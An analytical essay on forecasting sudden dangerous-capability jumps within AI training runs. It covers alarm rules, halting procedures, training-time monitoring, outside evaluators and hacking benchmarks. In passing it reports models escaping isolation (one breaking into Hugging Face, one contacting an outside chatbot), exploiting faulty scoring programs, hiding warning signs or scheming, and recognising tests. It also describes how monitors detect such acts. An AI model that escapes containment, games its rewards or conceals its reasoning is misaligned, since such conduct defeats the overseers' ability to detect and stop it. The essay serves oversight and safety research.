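This is the most practical method so far for an ability that no current model shows without help. It doesn't need a known circuit, and it gets around the problem that small or early models score zero. If a few hundred examples are enough to bring out a dangerous ability, that also matters for the security of the current checkpoint, because anyone who stole it could do the same.

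An error of 0.1 nats is small when planning the next model but large within a single run. Suppose the avoidable loss is 0.36 nats on day 60 of a 90-day run and shrinks with the fourth root of training time. It will fall by only 0.035 nats by the end of the run. The error would be larger than all of that remaining progress, and about as large as the gain from training four times as long. So a developer might be able to use the method to predict that an ability is likely to appear in this run or the next one, but probably not to predict the week.

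The evidence also comes from benchmarks on which larger open models had already succeeded, and most of the curves bend gradually. An ability that forms abruptly through a new circuit might not respond to fine-tuning until the circuit exists. A tuned model can also score slightly above chance without having the skill. Snell and colleagues saw the flat part of the curve rise after fine-tuning and attribute this mostly to trivial features the model learned from the examples.

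To test a checkpoint for a dangerous capability, the developer has to write a few hundred good examples of the harmful task and fine-tune the checkpoint on them. Both steps need tight security, and the developer has to write the examples before the run so that it can fine-tune and test a checkpoint within days.

### A rule fixed in advance

Before training starts, the developer should write down the precursor's threshold, the elicitation method, the forecast range, the pass mark for the capability and the response to an alarm. Otherwise, people who want the run to continue can find a reason to dismiss any alarm. Fixing these in advance also makes it possible to score the forecast afterwards, even if no jump occurs.

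Developers usually intervene during a frontier run, and the rule has to allow for this. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for covertly pursuing goals their developers didn't intend, describes the usual repairs in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026). When a model starts to exploit a faulty scoring program, for instance, a developer may fix the program and restart from an earlier checkpoint, or add training data to overwrite the behaviour. Either change could hasten or delay a jump. The rule should therefore state which changes cancel a forecast and how to make a new one.

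Apollo Research also warns that many reasonable fixes can amount to training against the warning signs. If a developer repeatedly responds to alarming written reasoning by training the model on reasoning that looks better, the model may learn to hide the problem. Similarly, a developer who trained a model until a precursor stopped triggering an alarm might remove the precursor without removing the ability. Apollo proposes that developers record every intervention and what prompted it, and let outside reviewers see the record. This would also show whether anyone had moved a threshold after an alarm.

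### Someone who can stop the run

An alarm is of little use if no one can act on it in time. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. This process can work if there are weeks to decide, but an alarm might come less than a week before the jump.

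OpenAI has faster procedures for misbehaviour during training. It strengthened them after July 2026, when one of its unreleased research models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the case looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

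That default is worth copying for capability warnings because it puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue training. A developer could commit to stopping training on the earliest date in the forecast range unless an evaluation has shown by then that the jump isn't imminent.

Stopping a model is already quick once someone decides to do it, but the decision takes longer. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts it if the system itself fails. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes an incident on 20 September 2026 in which an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later,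 but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

### What developers do during training now

Developers' policies have included some of these requirements for years. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of the companies' frameworks, lists conditions for halting development, an intention to bring out a model's full capabilities in tests, and timetables that can include tests during training. METR also notes that the policies differ in their approaches, so two companies with the same element in their policies may not test equally often or equally well.

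OpenAI has recently published the most detail about training itself. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model must pass a safety review before moving to each next stage, and that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a model if the evidence of safety falls short. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust alignment training to prevent harm by itself. It trains frontier models without internet access and monitors everything they produce. During training, it also tests how easy a model is to monitor, for example whether the model writes down an intention to cheat before cheating.

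These measures mostly catch a model doing something wrong rather than forecast what it will soon be able to do. But if a developer decides which runs to monitor by guessing their capabilities, a guess that is too low will leave a run unmonitored. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the model that broke into Hugging Face was running without monitoring because the company had underestimated its abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI now monitors all tool-using reinforcement learning for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. It estimates that this takes about 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models.

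Astra gives some idea of how long it takes to confirm a dangerous capability. OpenAI decided on 7 August that the model might have reached the Critical level for hacking, and announced on 1 September that further tests had confirmed it. Those 25 days are longer than the longest lead in the 90-day example. But OpenAI acted before the confirmation. From 7 August it monitored every use of Astra with tools, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested safeguards in smaller runs. Acting before confirmation is probably the only workable approach when a warning leaves a few days and a proper assessment takes weeks.

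In September OpenAI went further, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use. A fixed alarm rule, with its false-alarm rate and record in practice runs, would fit well in such a document.

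Outside evaluators have mostly seen models at the end of development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier. It gives three reasons such tests fall short. Some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether monitoring covers every use, as much as on the model. And models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests less informative.

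Apollo's July post adds that a model might show signs of scheming for a while during training and then learn to hide them. Testing intermediate checkpoints might catch those signs, while testing only the final model would come too late. Outsiders could give the developer a fixed set of tests to run, or they could query the checkpoints directly and follow up on anything odd. Both can happen while training continues, so they needn't delay a release. Apollo is looking for scheming rather than new capabilities, but a capability monitor could use the same checkpoints and much of the same access. Developers already do some of this privately, and Apollo mentions that Anthropic, for instance, has described part of its work as "training monitoring".

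Outside evaluators' access to training is improving. In September 2026, frontier companies promised to give them access similar to that of employees. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, with limits on what they can see, and study whether training encourages models to undermine human control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and three other assessors but points out that they provide less than the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may not achieve much if the evaluators' findings have little influence on development decisions.

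One way to start small, Apollo Research suggests, is for the developer and the evaluator to pick two checkpoints that are close together in training but behave very differently, with the developer sharing only the training data from between them. This would suit research on capability jumps particularly well. If a hacking score jumped between day 66 and day 67, researchers could begin looking for the cause with just one day's data, and they could use checkpoints from the weeks before to check whether any precursor had changed early enough to give warning.

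## Why might lessons from in-context learning not extend to dangerous capabilities?

Nearly all the successful forecasts of capability jumps so far concern induction, which is unusually easy to study. Researchers know which circuit performs it, and practically every language model forms that circuit soon after training starts. Neither is known to be true of hacking or of helping to design a biological weapon. Howe, whose induction forecasts are the best so far, doesn't claim to have shown that the method works on frontier models.

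### Nobody has mapped a hacking circuit

Howe's rule relied on a known precursor, the previous-token head, and Howe accepts that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor. Finding precursors is a task for interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models. A forecasting test like Howe's can only score the candidates those researchers propose.

Researchers may well find precursors to some dangerous capabilities. But Barez and colleagues warn that as models grow, the gap between their abilities and researchers' understanding of how those abilities work could widen. Researchers also usually find the circuits behind an ability in models that already have it, so the first model to acquire a dangerous ability would do so before anyone knew what precursor to look for.

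The next developer could still use a precursor found in that model as a warning sign. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, to complete a simulated attack on a company network. If Anthropic had found a precursor and shared it, OpenAI could have watched for it in its own training run.

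For now, developers are better off tracking component skills instead. According to The Decoder, UK AISI thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy, rather than the result of training models to hack. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that AI agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step, which suggests that this component matters most. If that is still true, a developer should track how many steps in a row a model completes reliably, since a model may have all the individual skills long before it can combine them.

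This gives a much vaguer warning than Howe's, because honest programming uses the same skills. The by-product view also makes the theory of reinforcement learning less useful for forecasting. In the two-choice model, the wait depends on how often the learner succeeds at the rewarded task. If nobody rewards hacking, the starting success rate at hacking doesn't set the wait, and a developer would have to work out how much progress on other tasks carries over to hacking.

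### Induction forms in the first hours

All five Pythia models that Howe examined had acquired induction by 2.1 billion tokens, or 0.7% of the roughly 300 billion each trained on. In a 90-day run at a constant pace, that would be the first 15 hours. A dangerous capability that needs long plans and expert knowledge would presumably appear much later, perhaps only during reinforcement learning.

In-context learning emerges early in training, so it may tell us little about capabilities that emerge late. This is an inference, but the theory gives some reason to take it seriously. Solvable models mostly start from small random weights, and the proofs for deep networks are strongest for the first escape from a saddle point. Late in training, a model already contains many circuits, and a new skill can build on them. The formulas for how long a skill takes to emerge depend on its starting strength,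 which nobody knows how to define in such a network.

Induction is also nearly certain to form, so a developer who predicted it at the start of every run would almost always be right. But a capability that tends to form late in training may never form, even in a run that could have produced it.

However, abrupt learning also happens later in training. Baherwani and colleagues found jumps on copying tasks throughout the Pythia runs. Sun and colleagues took a pretrained model and trained it on one type of puzzle for about 550 steps before its success rate rose sharply. Neither group presents its results as an answer to this objection, but the results do show that a skill learned late can plateau for a long time and then improve suddenly, though not that anyone could have predicted when.

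### Do combined skills arrive smoothly or suddenly?

Dangerous capabilities combine many skills, which could make them emerge either more gradually or more abruptly. Suppose a capability draws on ten skills, each of which forms abruptly on a random day of a 90-day run, independently of the others. If the test score is the average over the ten skills, it rises in ten small steps and looks gradual. If the capability needs all ten, it is absent until the last skill forms and then appears at once.

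| Skills needed | Average day of the jump | Standard deviation | Skills in place just before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 26 days | None |
| 3 | 68 | 17 days | 67% |
| 10 | 82 | 7 days | 90% |
| 30 | 87 | 3 days | 97% |

A capability that needs all ten skills arrives late, and as abruptly as the last skill to form. Its arrival date also varies less than that of a single skill, because the last of many random dates usually falls close to the end of the possible range. A developer who tested each skill separately would get decent notice, since the ninth skill forms on average eight days before the tenth.

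The assumptions are optimistic. If even one skill never forms, the capability never appears. A change in the training data could also make several skills form at once, which would remove most of the advance warning.

When the parts improve gradually, compounding mainly delays the rise and sharpens it only modestly. If the success rates of ten parts follow the same logistic curve, the chance that all ten work climbs from 10% to 90% in about 27% less time than the success rate of a single part does. Even with many more parts, the rise is never much more than 30% shorter than it is for a single part.

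An attacker also needs only one route that works. With three possible routes, each needing its own ten skills, the average date moves from day 82 to day 75, so a forecast based on the one route the developer knows about would give too late a date. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network, Zero Energy, which its designers deliberately built without a weak path. Two models still broke in, using routes that nobody had placed there.

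The picture in which every part must work seems closer to the truth for a single attack. UK AISI builds its practice networks, known as cyber ranges, as stages that a model has to complete in sequence, and METR's observation about stringing actions together also fits this picture. The smooth picture is right for an average over hundreds of tasks. A developer could therefore see a steady trend on a broad benchmark and a sudden change in whether the model can carry out a particular attack.

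### An ability can exist before a test shows it

Even a perfect forecast of when a circuit forms might not predict when a dangerous capability becomes usable. Evaluators can fail to elicit an ability the model already has, and better prompts or tools can extend what it can do after training ends.

A test's time limit can by itself decide the result. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives UK AISI's figures for Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429 per run. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168. If UK AISI had stopped each attempt after 24 hours, most of GPT-6 Astra's runs would have counted as failures and most of GPT-6.2 Astra's as successes. The results would then have looked like a jump, even though both models succeed every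 time when they have long enough.

A test can also be too easy to show further progress. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of known software flaws, so that benchmark couldn't show whether a later checkpoint was better. The company also worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that test too, and used far fewer tokens.

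Two arguments soften this objection. First, Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning can bring out an ability before ordinary prompts do, so a developer can forecast when the ability could first be elicited rather than when it will show up in a plain test. Second, if an ability requires a particular circuit, no prompt can elicit it before that circuit forms. A security team could then treat the date the circuit forms as the earliest date on which stolen weights would be dangerous. This second argument is an inference, and it fails if a tool can do the circuit's job, as when a model that can't carry out a calculation internally writes a program for it.

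### A test case: hacking in 2026

Recent gains in hacking look more like a jump than those in any other dangerous capability. UK AISI says that GPT-5.6 Sol did not solve the Zero Energy range in any attempt, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run. Constantin quotes the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, saying that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer. The range had taken five months to design, build and secure.

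UK AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the tests had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. These limits don't explain the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol unless the older model faced harder conditions.

The same two models look less far apart on other tests. The security company Irregular gives these scores in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
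|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

FrontierCyber uses real software and hardware, and CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack and recover from setbacks on the way. GPT-6 Astra's gains are large, but it didn't go from near failure to reliable success on any of these tests. (Oddly, GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on easy, medium and hard challenges, so the labels may say more about difficulty for people than for models.)

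#### How much can all-or-nothing scoring explain?

A model gets no credit on Zero Energy for almost breaking in, so a gradual improvement could produce a sudden change in the result. One can estimate how large that improvement would have to be. If an attack has L steps that must all succeed, and the overall success rate is S, the chance of an error at each step is roughly

error per step ≈ ln(1/S)/L

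Suppose that GPT-5.6 Sol's true success rate is 5%, low enough that a small number of tests could miss it. GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes in 11 completed runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 76%. Going from 5% to 76% would require errors per step to fall about elevenfold, for a chain of any length, because L cancels out. The scoring can hide whether the improvement was gradual, but a small improvement would not produce a difference this large.

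Better recovery from mistakes could explain part of the fall. Constantin reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen before in its ranges. This is weak evidence that something besides the score had changed.

An easier range shows a scoring effect more clearly, because evaluators counted completed steps as well as full completions. The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack, takes human professionals about 20 hours. According to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*, Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the next-best model, averaged 16 steps, and no earlier model had finished the attack.

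If all 32 steps were equally hard and each attempt ended at the first failure, models averaging 16 and 22 steps would finish about 22% and 46% of attempts. The success rate per step would have risen only from 95.3% to 97.6%. Both models finished less often than that, so a few late steps may be much harder, though ten attempts are too few to be sure. Either way, a model that gets 16 steps into an attack is not at the start of a plateau, and anyone tracking the step count would have roughly anticipated the first complete attack.

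#### Within a run or between models?

Zero Energy compares finished models, so its results can't show how quickly GPT-6 Astra acquired the ability during training. OpenAI's account doesn't settle this either. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, says that after evaluations "over the past few days" the company could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High. The post mentions no earlier forecast, and OpenAI's September post on Astra gives no scores for intermediate checkpoints. The ability could have appeared suddenly in early August, or it could have grown for weeks before anyone ran the right tests.

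The closest thing to evidence from within a run is a comparison of two checkpoints of Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a news report, says that the newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier one. The newer checkpoint also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at an industrial control range that no model had passed before. If the two checkpoints were equally good at The Last Ones, the newer one would still lead by at least this much almost one time in five by chance. Even a real doubling from 30% to 60% would not be a rise from near failure to reliable success.

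Public evidence suggests that hacking ability improved a great deal from one model to the next, and that all-or-nothing tests exaggerated how sudden the improvement was. We don't know whether it also jumped within a training run. Zero Energy doesn't prove that dangerous capabilities form the way induction does, and Irregular's partial gains don't rule it out.

### The smoother trends

Progress looks steadier when measured across many tasks. METR and UK AISI both measure a model's time horizon, which is how long human experts take to do tasks that the model can complete with a given reliability. METR usually sets the reliability at 50%.

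METR updated its measurements in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, focus on abilities that matter for automating AI research, which the full title describes as getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed task length doubling every four months, and some abilities have stayed on an exponential path now that the tests include much longer tasks.

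These trends are compatible with jumps on single tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks. If a model suddenly learned one of them, its average success rate across all 228 would rise by less than half a percentage point. A time horizon smooths over individual jumps much as pretraining loss does.

The scale itself can also create jumps. Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that improved at a constant pace would pass through the 2 to 30 minute range quickly, and its time horizon would seem to jump.

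Such a trend can give a developer a rough date for when models will be able to do a class of tasks. Suppose models can reliably do hacking tasks that take an expert 5 hours, and the developer worries about tasks that take 20 hours, which are two doublings away. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes UK AISI's estimates of the doubling time for hacking, which was 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. The first estimate puts the 20-hour tasks 16 months away, and the second about 9. Newer models, including Mythos Preview, then outpaced the earlier projections too. So even a smooth trend can give a warning that comes too late.

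The starting point is uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that METR's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less certain. If the human completion times had a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of four months, that would move the date when the horizon reaches any given threshold by almost five months. An error of that size is tolerable for planning the next model but too large for deciding what to do next week.

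Not all abilities follow the trend either. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. If models repeatedly score zero on a task that requires judgement, we can't tell from the success rate alone whether they are far from the ability or near the end of a plateau.

### What developers would have to publish

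Developers could settle whether hacking ability jumped within a run by testing old checkpoints. They would have to use the same prompts, tools and time limit for every checkpoint, and report partial progress alongside complete successes. For GPT-6 Astra, the possible results are fairly easy to interpret:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Partial progress and complete successes both leap between neighbouring checkpoints | A jump within the run |
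| Partial progress climbs steadily, and complete successes take off late | All-or-nothing scoring |
| The earliest checkpoint from reinforcement learning already beats the finished GPT-5.6 Sol | A difference between models, probably from pretraining |

Testing checkpoints wouldn't cost much for a frontier developer. At GPT-6 Astra's median price of $429 per attempt, ten attempts by each of 20 checkpoints would cost about $86,000, although failed attempts might run longer and cost more. Ten attempts are enough to recognise a large jump, because a checkpoint that fails all ten probably has a true success rate below 26%, and one that succeeds in all ten probably has a rate above 74%. If the scores changed sharply, the developer could test more checkpoints from that part of the run.

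Commercial secrecy is a bigger obstacle than cost. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal company data, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and say whether any finding depended on that material.

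A similar arrangement could work for capability jumps. A developer could give each checkpoint's position as a percentage of the run, without revealing the amount of compute, the data or the training method, and outside evaluators could confirm that the developer hadn't left out inconvenient checkpoints. The developer would also have to publish the alarms it raised during training, including those that weren't followed by a jump, because otherwise nobody could calculate a false-alarm rate.

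Even so, one frontier run gives only one date for each jump. Howe points out that frontier developers have no repeated runs at full size and no runs in which they have blocked a capability. Howe considers a library of blocked runs the most practical thing they could take from the induction work. They could start with small models and publish those results in full without revealing how they train their largest ones.
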